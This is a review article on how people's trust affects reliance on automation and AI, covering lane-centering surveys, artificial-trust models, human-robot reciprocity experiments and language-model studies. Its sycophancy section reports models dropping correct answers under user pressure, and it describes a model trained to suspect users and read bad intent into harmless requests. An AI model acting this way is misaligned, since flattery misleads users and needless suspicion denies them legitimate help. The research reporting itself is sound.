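# How beliefs about an AI system's trust and intentions affect reliance, override and acceptance

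## Trust, reliance, override and acceptance

People who use an automated system judge how well it works, and they may also come to believe that the system, or the company behind it, means them well or ill. If the system monitors them, they may conclude that it does not trust them. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study how these beliefs affect whether people follow the system's output, correct it, turn it off or keep using it for years. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this research back to the computer decision aids and nuclear power plants of the 1980s. The research now also covers artificial intelligence (AI), from driverless cars to chatbots.

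Much of the early interest came from accidents. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review on which most later work builds, recall the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. People also make the opposite mistake, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. In ordinary speech, "trust" covers all of these cases, which makes the word too broad, and a simpler case helps to separate its meanings.

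Lee and See define trust as an attitude. A driver trusts lane-centering, a system that steers to keep her car in the middle of its lane, if she expects it to help her achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. She relies on the system when she leaves the steering to it, whatever she thinks of it. She overrides it when she rejects, changes or interrupts one of its outputs or actions, for example by nudging the wheel to move away from a lorry while the system keeps running. Switching it off is different because that stops the system as a whole. Acceptance is the slower decision to adopt the system and keep using it, and it shows in whether she leaves the feature enabled month after month.

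The car's design partly determines which of these a turn of the wheel amounts to. Ford's and Nissan's lane-centering stays on while the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. Tesla's and General Motors' stops, and a Tesla driver must then reactivate it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, surveyed 1,260 owners of such cars and showed them a video of a pickup towing a trailer, its tyres touching the lane line. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners of the systems that allow steering were 40% less likely to say they would pass the pickup with no hands on the wheel. When the pickup weaved, the difference rose to 48%. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, thinks it plausible that drivers hesitate to intervene when they will have to keep reactivating the system.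 The owners were answering about imagined situations, and Tesla buyers may differ from Ford buyers in other ways. Still, Mueller's explanation could hold even if both groups trusted their systems equally.

Acceptance has the same problem, because drivers may leave a feature on for reasons other than trust. IIHS researchers inspected nearly 2,400 vehicles at dealerships and found lane departure warning or prevention switched on in 87% of them, compared with 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports growing acceptance, but also that more cars now put the off switch in a settings menu instead of on a button, and that fewer of them beep. An older study, IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, had already found the feature on in 86% of Volvo XC90s, where turning it off takes several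 menu steps. Drivers left visual speed warnings on in 71% of vehicles and audible ones in 14%, a gap that differences in trust probably don't explain. Annoyance is still a complaint in the industry, as McNamara (2026) reports from the European crash-testing body Euro NCAP in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*.

### How trust and behaviour come apart

Trust makes reliance more likely, but each can occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance without trust is just as common. A clerk with one minute per file may accept a program's recommendation because she has no time to check it, and an observer could not tell her from a clerk who trusts the program. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess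 the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), list time pressure and social conformity as two things that can be mistaken for trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a cross-cultural study that provides some evidence of reliance without trust in advice-taking. Its participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

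Override and switching off are also poor signs of distrust. The driver who steers away from the lorry may think the lane-centering is excellent but want more room. A user can switch off a system she trusts because it beeps. Users who distrust a system may still leave it on because their employer requires it or because the manufacturer has provided no way to switch it off, as with front crash prevention in many current cars.

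Part of the confusion comes from rival definitions. The most cited one outside engineering comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. A willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See use a model with separate steps, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They separate the steps because workload and self-confidence also affect intentions and behaviour, so a researcher who defines trust as an intention or a behaviour will attribute some effects of those other factors to trust.

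Mayer and colleagues separate being willing to take a risk from taking it, and give a rule that links the two. A person compares her trust in the other party with the risk she perceives in the situation, and takes the risk only if her trust is greater. "Risk" here means the gains and losses she expects for reasons unconnected with that party. The rule explains how behaviour can change while trust stays constant. In the IIHS survey, owners of every kind of system were more willing to steer beside the pickup than on an empty road, though their cars were the same in both cases.

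Over-reliance and under-reliance are errors of behaviour. Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for roughly the same errors, and reserve "overtrust" and "distrust" for attitudes that exceed or fall short of what the system can do. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's ability. An error of attitude does not always lead to an error of behaviour. A driver may have far too much faith in her lane-centering and still keep her hands on the wheel because the car requires it. Correcting the attitude does not always correct the behaviour either. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.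 Misuse is still a practical problem. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) ranks misuse of these systems, along with distraction by in-vehicle features, ahead of mechanical problems as a danger on the road.

### The beliefs on which trust rests

Lee and See drew largely on research about trust between people to explain what trust is based on. Mayer and colleagues had reviewed that research and found three recurring characteristics of the trusted party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a particular domain, so someone may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that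 the other party follows principles the truster finds acceptable.

Ability, integrity and benevolence vary independently. Mayer and colleagues describe a possible mentor who has outstanding ability and known integrity but no attachment to the employee. She might not tell this mentor about her mistakes, since the mentor might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. A mentor who is fond of her but does not know how the organisation works could also harm her career.

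For automation, Lee and See replace the three with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, such as how steadily the car has held its lane so far. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A driver who knows that lane-centering depends on cameras can guess that snow over the lane markings will cause trouble. Purpose is why the designers built the system, here to assist an attentive driver, not replace her.

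Beliefs about intention fall under purpose, which Lee and See (2004) match with benevolence. They acknowledge that loyalty and goodwill presuppose a party with intentions, and that automation has none. But they argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may also attribute motives to the machine itself once it takes on human traits such as speech. A user who believes that a system means well may therefore be thinking of either the company or the machine, and a questionnaire that doesn't distinguish between them will mix the two beliefs.

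"Purpose" is ambiguous in a second way, because it can mean either that someone is using the system as its designers intended or that the system is meant to serve the user's interests. A gambling app that keeps people gambling does what its makers wanted but may not serve its users' interests. Everett and colleagues notice this ambiguity in one published trust questionnaire, whose purpose items cover whether the system was made for the task but not whether anyone's intentions were good. Perceived goodwill, a person's belief that the system or those who run it aim to benefit them, is therefore narrower than purpose in Lee and See's sense.

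Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship goes on, because it takes time to learn whether someone cares about you. With machines, beliefs about purpose can come first. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See discuss, operators read a description of the automation's purpose beforehand. They started with something like faith in it and only later judged it on dependability and predictability. This makes sense, because a new user has the manual and the advertising but no track record to go on.

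Mayer and colleagues' model covers trust in only one direction, from the person who trusts to the party she trusts. It does not include a system's estimate of whether its user can and will do a task (artificial trust), or the user's belief that the system trusts her (felt trust).

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify trust, and people can overestimate or underestimate it. Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how a person forms an opinion of a system's trustworthiness. It starts from the facts about the system, such as its accuracy on a given set of data. Each person also has individual standards that she requires the system to meet. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which the facts satisfy her standards for a particular task at a particular time. Perceived trustworthiness is her own judgment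 of how well the system meets those standards, often made without assessing all of them.

A user cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so she judges it from cues. In the model, this can go wrong in four ways. Suppose the quality of a system's training data is a relevant cue. If the company publishes nothing about the data, the cue is unavailable. If the information is behind a faint hyperlink, she may not detect it. If she reads it but gives it less weight than three or four experiences of her own, she has used it badly. She may also rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a human-like appearance, which often raises people's opinion of a system even though designers can give one to any system, good or bad.

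Whether a system is trustworthy for someone depends a lot on that person's standards. If doctors require a diagnostic system to do better than they would alone, a novice may reasonably be satisfied with 85% accuracy where an expert needs 95%. A system can also meet the same standard for one person and not for another. Two patients may both require that a system classify melanoma with 90% accuracy. If it is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, it is trustworthy for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin.

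Everett and colleagues define actual trustworthiness more simply, by the objective characteristics that make something worthy of trust. The definition relative to the person handles the melanoma case better, but Schlicker and colleagues accept its odd consequence that someone makes the system more trustworthy by lowering her standards. That seems tolerable when her expectations were unrealistic, but the definition is less useful to a regulator who has to certify one system for everybody.

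In the lane-centering survey, owners tended to believe that their system stayed on while they steered. Even owners of systems that cut out tended to believe this, although they could have noticed the cutout whenever they moved the wheel. Yet their answers about what they would do on the road followed the system's real design, not their mistaken belief. Mueller calls this an implicit influence. If she is right, experience can shape reliance without involving any belief that the driver could report, and neither Lee and See's sequence nor the assessment model has an obvious place for that.

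### Does it make sense to trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, makes this argument against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan first sets out what trust between people involves. The trusting person is confident that the other will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they do not, in which case she may feel betrayed. She also believes they have the right kind of motive, which is goodwill towards her on an "affective" account and a commitment to do what they ought on a "normative" account.

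AI can satisfy the first three conditions, but Ryan argues that it fails the others because it has no emotional states and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. A "rational" account defines trust as just a prediction that the other party will perform, whatever their motives. AI fully meets this definition, but Ryan thinks this shows only that the rational account describes reliance, not trust. Ryan also thinks that mistakenly calling AI trustworthy does harm by drawing responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

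The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds that machines can appear to us as "quasi-others" and so receive a kind of "quasi trust", whether or not they meet the strict conditions for trust. Ryan agrees that people can say they trust such things but calls this misplaced trust. Everett and colleagues point out that even if the philosophers are right about what AI is, whether people treat it as something they can trust is a separate, empirical question. They cite a study in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a sensible sentence, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five.

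The two positions are compatible, because Ryan's claim is about what would justify the attitude and Everett and colleagues' is about whether people have it. The moon sentences are fairly limited evidence that they do, since people might say they trust an AI system and mean only that it works. Lee and See's definition of trust also doesn't mention motive, so Ryan would call much of what they call trust "reliance", a word that usually refers to a behaviour elsewhere in this literature. Ryan's conditions suggest a more demanding test than asking which sentences sound natural. An experimenter can ask people how they feel when a system fails them. Those who merely counted on it should feel disappointed, while those who credited it with goodwill should feel betrayed.

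## What it means for an AI system to trust its user

Roboticists also study a machine's trust in a person. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) describes a robot that loosens the screws of an electric car battery after a worker has put the battery in place. If the worker lays it the wrong way round, the robot's screwdriver may hit the battery's modules. A robot with no trust in the worker would waste time verifying everything he did, but trusting him unconditionally would be dangerous. Alhaji and colleagues want the robot to estimate how far it can rely on the worker, and to move more slowly or with less force when the estimate drops. They were proposing a line of research and had no results yet.

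An AI system's trust in its user is usually called artificial trust. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, define it as the system's belief about a person's trustworthiness, and acknowledge that a computed assessment differs from human trust. Ryan's objection that AI has no emotional states doesn't count against this definition, because the "belief" can be a number in a program's memory.

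The estimate is separate from the behaviour that expresses it, such as taking the worker's advice, handing him a task or not checking what he did. Both are separate from felt trust, the worker's belief that the robot trusts him. Any of them can occur without the others:

- A bank's software may rate an applicant as highly reliable while the bank's rules still require it to check every document. The applicant sees only the checks and may well conclude that the bank distrusts her.
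- Ford's lane-centering gives way when the driver nudges the wheel, and it does so without assessing how well she drives.
- A self-service till may carry a sign about how much the shop trusts its customers and still weigh every item. A customer who believes the sign feels trusted, though the till has no estimate of her and checks everything.

Experimenters can set how much trust an AI system signals separately from what it computes about the user. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (Zonca and Sciutti, 2021) describes a study in which researchers controlled how much a humanoid robot appeared to trust each participant's judgements. People can also feel distrusted without knowing what the system has computed about them. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), some chatbot users felt insulted and surveilled when a refusal seemed to treat them as a risk.

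### The Delft can-and-will model

A group at Delft University of Technology has published one of the few models of artificial trust simple enough to work through by hand. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, built it for a computer game in which a person and a virtual robot search rooms, clear obstacles and carry victims to safety. The robot's trust in the person for a task is the sum of two beliefs, one about whether she can do it and one about whether she will:

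trust(task) = can(task) + will(task)

The robot keeps separate beliefs for searching, clearing and rescuing, because someone may be good at one and poor at another. All start at 0. After each relevant act, the robot moves a belief up or down by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the task is and how much the partners depend on each other for it. The total stays between -1 and 1.

If the player reports a critically injured victim in a room and the robot finds nobody there, the model treats this as a serious failure and lowers both beliefs by 0.4. A false report about a mildly injured victim lowers them by 0.2.

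| Event | Can | Will | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False report, critically injured victim | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.8 |
| False report, mildly injured victim | -0.6 | -0.6 | -1 (the sum is -1.2) |

These figures leave out the model's preference term, which adjusts the "will" belief on the assumption that people prefer easier tasks.

A trust value of -0.8 affects what the robot does only if the model's confidence, a separate value between 0 and 1, has passed a threshold. Confidence rises when successive observations agree, so it may still be too low after a single false report. Once confidence passes the threshold, the robot compares its trust with the level that the task requires. If trust is too low, the robot stops waiting for the player and clears the stones alone; otherwise, it leaves her to search her room and searches another.

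In one version of the game, the robot also announces changes in its trust, and the message after a false report begins "Since you lied about finding a critical victim". The model does not distinguish lies from mistakes, so a player who clicked on the wrong room gets the same message and the same deduction. The experiment tested the effect of these announcements. Players who received explanations of the robot's trust reported more trust in the robot than players who received no information about it.

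When the beliefs are added together, willingness can offset inability. A player who is eager but unable to clear obstacles might score 0.5 for "will" and -0.5 for "can", which gives 0, the same trust as for a stranger, even though only the stranger might clear the obstacle. If the beliefs were probabilities, multiplying them would avoid this, since the person has to be both able and willing.

The "will" belief is also hard to infer from behaviour. In their earlier study, Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 54 people collect products in a simulated supermarket alongside simple artificial agents. They looked for signs of ability in successful work, of benevolence in helping a teammate, and of integrity in keeping one's word. These signs had some bearing on trustworthiness, but the players' strategies and the trade-offs they weighed mattered more. Someone who ignores a request for help may have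 a quicker route to the team's goal. A robot that concludes this person is unwilling to help will predict their behaviour correctly only until the trade-offs change.

### Trust, politeness or a fixed rule

Many systems defer to their users without being designed to estimate anything about them. One way to tell whether this deference expresses trust is to ask what would change it. If it varies with evidence about the user's ability or willingness, it involves some estimate of her. If it varies with whether she is watching or how pleased she will be, it is better called politeness. If it is the same for every user, it is a fixed rule.

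A coding assistant that asks permission before every deletion, from novices and senior engineers alike, is following a rule. The rule reflects the developer's opinion of deletions and tells the user nothing about herself, though she may still feel trusted with the decision, or nagged. An assistant that stopped asking users whose past approvals had turned out well would be using artificial trust. Its most trusted users would then see the fewest requests for their opinion. (In the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine should let a person stop it, deference does depend on how well the machine expects the person to choose.)

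A car that hands back control is usually not showing trust in its driver. Suppose snow hides the lane markings and the lane-centering stops with a warning sound. The handover happens because the cameras can't detect the markings, and it would happen in the same way if the driver had fallen asleep. It would be dangerous for her to take it as a sign that the car had judged her ready. A car that first checked whether her eyes were on the road, and pulled over if they were not, would have at least a crude version of the "can" belief, that she is able to take over.

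The hardest chatbot to classify is one that abandons a right answer when a user insists on a wrong one. Researchers call this excessive deference sycophancy, and many explain it as approval-seeking that models learn from human ratings. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this explanation on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who had supposedly made it.

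The models followed claims from every kind of source, but they followed an apparently credible one, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and this made little difference.

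That is fairly good evidence against politeness aimed at an audience, but weaker evidence against politeness as a habit, because a habit learned from human ratings could persist without an audience. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, cite earlier work that may explain this. It found that models assume by default that the user is a reliable source, and that prompting them to assume this less reduces sycophancy. On factual questions, then, models seem to give in more from misplaced trust than from politeness.

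Personal questions may differ from factual ones. When Cheng and colleagues asked models what people requesting personal advice wanted, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". Changing how the models internally represented these assumptions about users changed how much they flattered. Comforting someone because she seems to want comfort is politeness, however reliable the model estimates her to be. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that factual and social sycophancy share a mechanism.

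An AI system can also defer to its user because its developer's written rules require it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' behaviour specifications, quotes a specification under which the assistant should not say "yes" to everything and should push back politely where necessary, but should respect the user's final decisions. A chatbot that drops its objection to a user's choice of job may only be following that rule, rather than trusting the user's judgement.

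Training a chatbot to give in less doesn't necessarily make it better at judging when to trust its user. In the comparison by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. With a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. On half of those questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the source was right. Opus 5 was less gullible, but it also ignored most of the good corrections.

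### How language models judge the people they deal with

A model that weighs a claim may not be judging the person who makes it. Lerman and Dover (2025) studied judgements of people more directly in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*. They gave five models from OpenAI and Google descriptions of a person whose competence, benevolence and integrity were each high or low, and asked for a decision, such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave a babysitter with the children. They ran 43,200 simulations and put the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

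Models and people both responded to the descriptions broadly as Mayer and colleagues' account of trust would predict, but the models responded more strongly. In a scenario about rating a senior manager, the ratings for high and low competence differed by an average of 3.58 points among the models and 1.57 among the people. People also tended to form one overall impression, so a competent manager also seemed kinder and more honest, whereas the models judged these qualities more separately. Some of the models' consistency may come from the study's design, because Lerman and Dover compared repeated runs of a single model with responses from many different people.

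The models also reacted more than people did to facts that should not matter. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. A religious label could change the recommended loan by between $2,000 and $14,000, depending on the model.

Lerman and Dover use the phrase "emulated trust" because they infer the trust from the model's decisions. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that small open models internally represent whether the user means harm, with "benign" as the default. In one of these models, the representation affected whether the model refused a request.

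Training a model on text about users in general can change how it judges a particular user. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented articles about how people use AI. Each copy's articles covered the same 1,625 situations but gave users a different motive. The copy trained on articles about exploitative users later inferred bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies and the original model.

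Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and sends any part of it to another player, the amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the suspicious copy sent 8 cents to a person. It sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so its distrust was specific to people. A second model, OLMo, showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

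Their results also show that a model can expect a good return from a user and still send little money. When the other player was an AI user with a good record, the suspicious copy expected about as much back as a copy trained on stories of helpful users, roughly $15 on a stake of $10. But it sent only $3.70, while the other copy sent about $8.60. The suspicious copy also gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, which caution is unlikely to produce. The training probably changed the model's own conduct as well as its view of people. If so, some of the money it kept reflects meanness rather than distrust.

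### Does trust have to be mutual?

Roboticists and sociologists disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for a relation between a person and a machine. In *Trusting robots*, Schäfer, Esterbauer and Kubicek (2024) define trust in a robot as an asymmetric relation, which they describe from the perspective of the human who trusts. They adapt Mayer and colleagues' one-way model, so in their view a robot's inability to trust is irrelevant to whether people trust it. Hannibal and Weiss (2022) describe a related view, common in robotics, that a robot's performance determines whether trust in it is justified.

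Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, make a sociological case against this, arguing that trust between people is a mutual commitment that changes what each may do. The trusting person submits to the other's judgement, which the other could exploit for gain. The trusted person owes loyalty in return, and the trusting person owes some restraint in checking and interfering. A robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray her, and it would be absurd for her to demand that it treat her as she deserves. If the robot's own perspective doesn't matter, she is treating it as a dependable tool, which Wacquez and colleagues, like Ryan, call reliance.

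The Delft robot would not satisfy them, even though it has an estimate of its partner and announces it, because it submits to nobody's judgement and loses nothing if a rescue fails. Zonca and Sciutti mention Man and Damasio's ambitious suggestion that robots should have a goal of self-preservation, which would at least give a robot something to lose.

But mutuality seems too strict a test even among people. A patient can trust a surgeon who has never met her and has formed no view of her. A sociologist might reply that the surgeon does depend on the patient, for instance to be honest about her medicines, or that the patient really trusts the hospital. Wacquez and colleagues accept trust in institutions as genuine and complain that robotics research leaves it out. They propose a middle ground, in which trust is an unreflective way of engaging with a situation, including any machines in it.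 They also concede that people hold robots to social expectations and can react to a robot's breach much as they would to a person's.

Zonca and Sciutti's claim that trust may need reciprocity is about psychology, not the definition of trust. They suggest that people's trust in a robot depends partly on the trust it shows them. They also suggest that it could be useful for a robot to withdraw its trust from someone who distrusts it. For example, if a robot did this to an elderly patient who refused its help, she might notice that she had broken a social norm and become more willing to accept the help.

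Alhaji and colleagues think a robot should often respond to excessive trust by trusting the person less, because a worker who trusts the robot too much may stop paying attention. Zonca and Sciutti see a similar danger in care work, where a robot that reciprocated a patient's trust by giving her more freedom could let her try to walk when she is likely to fall.

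## Do people rely more on a system that shows trust in them?

The idea that people trust a robot more when it shows trust in them, which Zonca and Sciutti defend, depends on three premises:

1. People notice that the system trusts them.
2. They take this trust as a sign of goodwill.
3. They return it by relying more on the system.

The premises are plausible because people often treat one another this way. An employee whose new manager asks for her opinion and acts on it may warm to the manager and pay more attention to the manager's advice. Zonca and Sciutti regard such reciprocity as a social norm.

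But a system that defers to its user also gives her evidence about its competence. Suppose a diagnostic program suggests pneumonia, the doctor says bronchitis, and the program changes its answer to bronchitis. The doctor may conclude that the program was unsure or isn't very good. She may also conclude that she is better at diagnosis than she had thought. Either conclusion gives her a reason to rely on the program less next time, and that reason doesn't depend on a social norm.

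A user can react in both ways at once. If the doctor feels she owes the program some consideration but also thinks less of its competence, the two reactions may cancel out, and an experimenter who measured only her reliance would find no change. So it helps to measure what people think of a system separately from how much they rely on it. It also helps to know how strong the effect is between people, where the norm should be strongest.

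### Human partners who listen

Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, measured the effect between people with a design that robotics researchers later adapted. Each of 20 participants saw a series of dots on a screen and marked where the first one had appeared. She then saw a partner's answer to the same question. On some turns she could revise her own answer by moving it towards the partner's, and on others she watched the partner revise. The researchers measured how far she moved:

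influence = (final answer − first answer) / (partner's answer − first answer)

If a person's first answer is 10, her partner's is 14 and she settles on 11, the influence is 0.25. The score ranges from 0 if she ignores her partner to 1 if she adopts the partner's answer. The partner's susceptibility is how far it moves towards her answers, calculated in the same way from its revisions.

Participants believed they had three partners in other rooms, but an algorithm produced all the partners' answers, with equal accuracy for each. One partner moved a long way towards the participant's answers, another hardly moved, and the third never had a turn to revise. Participants took more advice from the partner who moved a long way than from either of the others. They took about as much from the one who hardly moved as from the one who never had a turn, so they seem to have rewarded a partner for listening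 rather than punished one for not listening. They also rated all three as about equally accurate, so it is unlikely that they simply thought more highly of someone who agreed with them.

The experiment gives less support to the premise about goodwill. On a ten-point scale, participants liked the susceptible partner (7.6) more than the stubborn one (5.9), but no more than the partner who never revised (7.5). How much participants liked a partner also had no detectable effect on how strongly they reciprocated. Liking someone differs from believing that they mean well, but the two probably go together. Mahmoodi and colleagues' explanation from the start was that people enjoy having influence over a partner and listen in return so as not to lose it. If so, participants reciprocated more to keep their influence than out of gratitude.

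In a follow-up experiment, participants worked with a single partner whose susceptibility to their influence changed partway through. They followed the partner more while it was susceptible, with influence scores 0.05 to 0.08 higher, depending on which behaviour came first. Mahmoodi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new participants and told them the partner was a computer. The extra reliance disappeared, and most participants followed the computer slightly less while it was susceptible. Overall, though, they followed it more than the other participants followed their supposed human partner (0.42 against 0.34).

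### The iCub experiment

A computer with no body or voice may not bring out a social norm. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, used a humanoid robot called iCub. Zonca and Sciutti rely on this experiment in their case for reciprocity. The same study first circulated under the title "If you trust me, I will trust you".

Zonca and colleagues put 25 people in a robot group and 25 in a computer group. The robot group first met the robot iCub, which waved, introduced itself, followed their faces with its gaze and pointed at a tablet as if ready to play. They then did the task in another room, where they could not see the robot. The computer group heard only that their partner was a computer. The same algorithm generated the partner's answers in both groups, so the groups differed in what people believed about their partner and in whether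 they had met it.

Participants estimated the distance between two red dots, which flashed one after the other on a line, 8 to 16 centimetres apart. They then touched a point further along the line and tried to make the new gap match the gap between the dots. They first did this alone. In the next stage they also saw the partner's estimate and chose a final answer anywhere between it and their own. They received no feedback on their accuracy. They believed that their pay depended on their accuracy and that the partner could see their final answers.

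The partner was much more accurate than the participants, but they didn't realise it. On a 10-point scale, the robot group rated their own accuracy at 6.4 and the robot's at 6.2, while the computer group rated their own at 6.3 and the computer's at 5.5. Average influence was 0.35 for the robot and 0.26 for the computer. Both groups therefore relied too little on good advice before the partner had shown any trust in them.

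In the last stage, the participant and the partner took turns making the final decision. The partner was susceptible in one block of trials, moving its answer on average 64% of the way to the participant's estimate, and unsusceptible in another, moving it 18% of the way. Every participant completed both blocks, and half did the susceptible block first. Zonca and colleagues compared each block with the earlier stage, in which the partner never revised its answers.

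| Change from the earlier stage | Robot group | Computer group |
|---|---|---|
| Error in people's own estimates, susceptible partner | rose by 0.02 | fell by 0.02 |
| Error in people's own estimates, unsusceptible partner | no significant change | fell by 0.02 |
| Influence of the partner, susceptible partner | no significant change | rose by 0.03 |
| Influence of the partner, unsusceptible partner | no significant change | rose by 0.04 |

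The errors are fractions of the true length, so a rise of 0.02 is about a quarter of a centimetre on a 12-centimetre gap. That is a small change, but it is in the wrong direction. Participants made their first estimate on each trial before seeing their partner's, so they could improve only by learning from the partner's earlier answers. The computer group improved, but the robot group got worse while the robot was deferring to them, and their estimates drifted further from the robot's.

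Zonca and colleagues conclude that people took the robot's deference as a sign of incompetence and stopped learning from it. But in their final answers, which the robot could supposedly see, participants still followed it as much as before. On this interpretation, they had lost confidence in the robot but were too polite to show it.

There is good evidence that people noticed the robot's behaviour. In a pilot study, participants said afterwards that they had noticed the change in the partner. In the main experiment, the more susceptible the partner was, the higher people rated their own accuracy relative to the partner's. This gap could widen because people thought less of the partner, as they would if they took deference as a sign of incompetence, or because they thought more of themselves. Mahmoodi and colleagues reported the two ratings separately and found that only people's ratings of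 themselves changed. A participant who feels flattered may stop using the robot's answers as a guide without thinking any less of the robot.

The computer group's results do not fit the rival reading well, because the computer deferred exactly as much as the robot and people still learned from it. Zonca and colleagues suggest that watching the computer balance its own estimate against theirs gave participants the idea of doing the same. If they are right, deference does not count against every machine, though it may count more against one that has first presented itself as a capable partner.

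The claim about politeness is weaker than the claim about learning. It rests on one measure getting worse while another stayed flat, which doesn't show that courtesy kept the second from getting worse too. Estimating a length and combining two estimates are different skills, and the susceptible robot might have affected only one of them.

In a more direct test, people did not follow the susceptible robot more than the unsusceptible one, although Mahmoodi's participants had followed susceptible partners more when they believed those partners were human. Influence was 0.02 lower with the susceptible partner in both groups, and neither difference was statistically significant. This null result is fairly informative because a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the robot group of about −0.04 to just above zero, which excludes the increase of 0.05 to 0.08 found between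 people. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because the statistical model allows people to differ in how much they follow a partner in general but not in how they react to a susceptible one. The experiment also had no group with a supposed human partner, so the comparison with people relies on a different task in a different laboratory.

Zonca and colleagues then tested whether participants were following the robot in order to keep its attention. They announced a last block in which the partner would make 11 decisions in a row, then the participant would make 11, and the experiment would end. During those last 11 decisions, participants had nothing to gain from pleasing the partner. Influence fell by 0.034 in the robot group, which was statistically significant, and by 0.016 in the computer group, which was not. The difference between the two falls was also not significant (p = 0.35),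 and Zonca and colleagues accept that they cannot conclude from it whether robots differ from computers.

Another problem with this test is that the analysis pools everyone in the robot group, although about half of them owed the robot no favours. The partner kept the behaviour it had shown in the block just before, so these people went into the last block with an unsusceptible robot. The last block also came at the end of a long session, when some people may have been tired. Zonca and Sciutti summarise the experiment more confidently, writing that people were unwilling to reveal their distrust of the robot if they expected to interact with it again.

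Zonca and colleagues suggest why people might reciprocate less with a robot than with a human partner. People may not worry about a robot's welfare, may mistake its deference for uncertainty, or may doubt that their actions will affect its later behavior. Participants also knew nothing about the robot's motives. Zonca and Sciutti think reciprocity may also require a person to believe that her partner knows the social norm, since she otherwise has little reason to follow it. A longer or friendlier meeting with iCub, or having the robot in the same room, might have changed the result. The task also involved measurement and had a right answer, so the result could differ for opinions on social questions.

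Other studies that Zonca and Sciutti cite found warmer reactions to robots that show weakness. In one, people who played a group game with a robot that expressed vulnerability became more willing to admit their own difficulties to their teammates. In another, people were more willing to trust and work with a robot that blamed itself for the team's failures. But a robot can take the blame for a mistake without showing trust in its partner, so these studies show at most that people can respond warmly to a robot that shows weakness.

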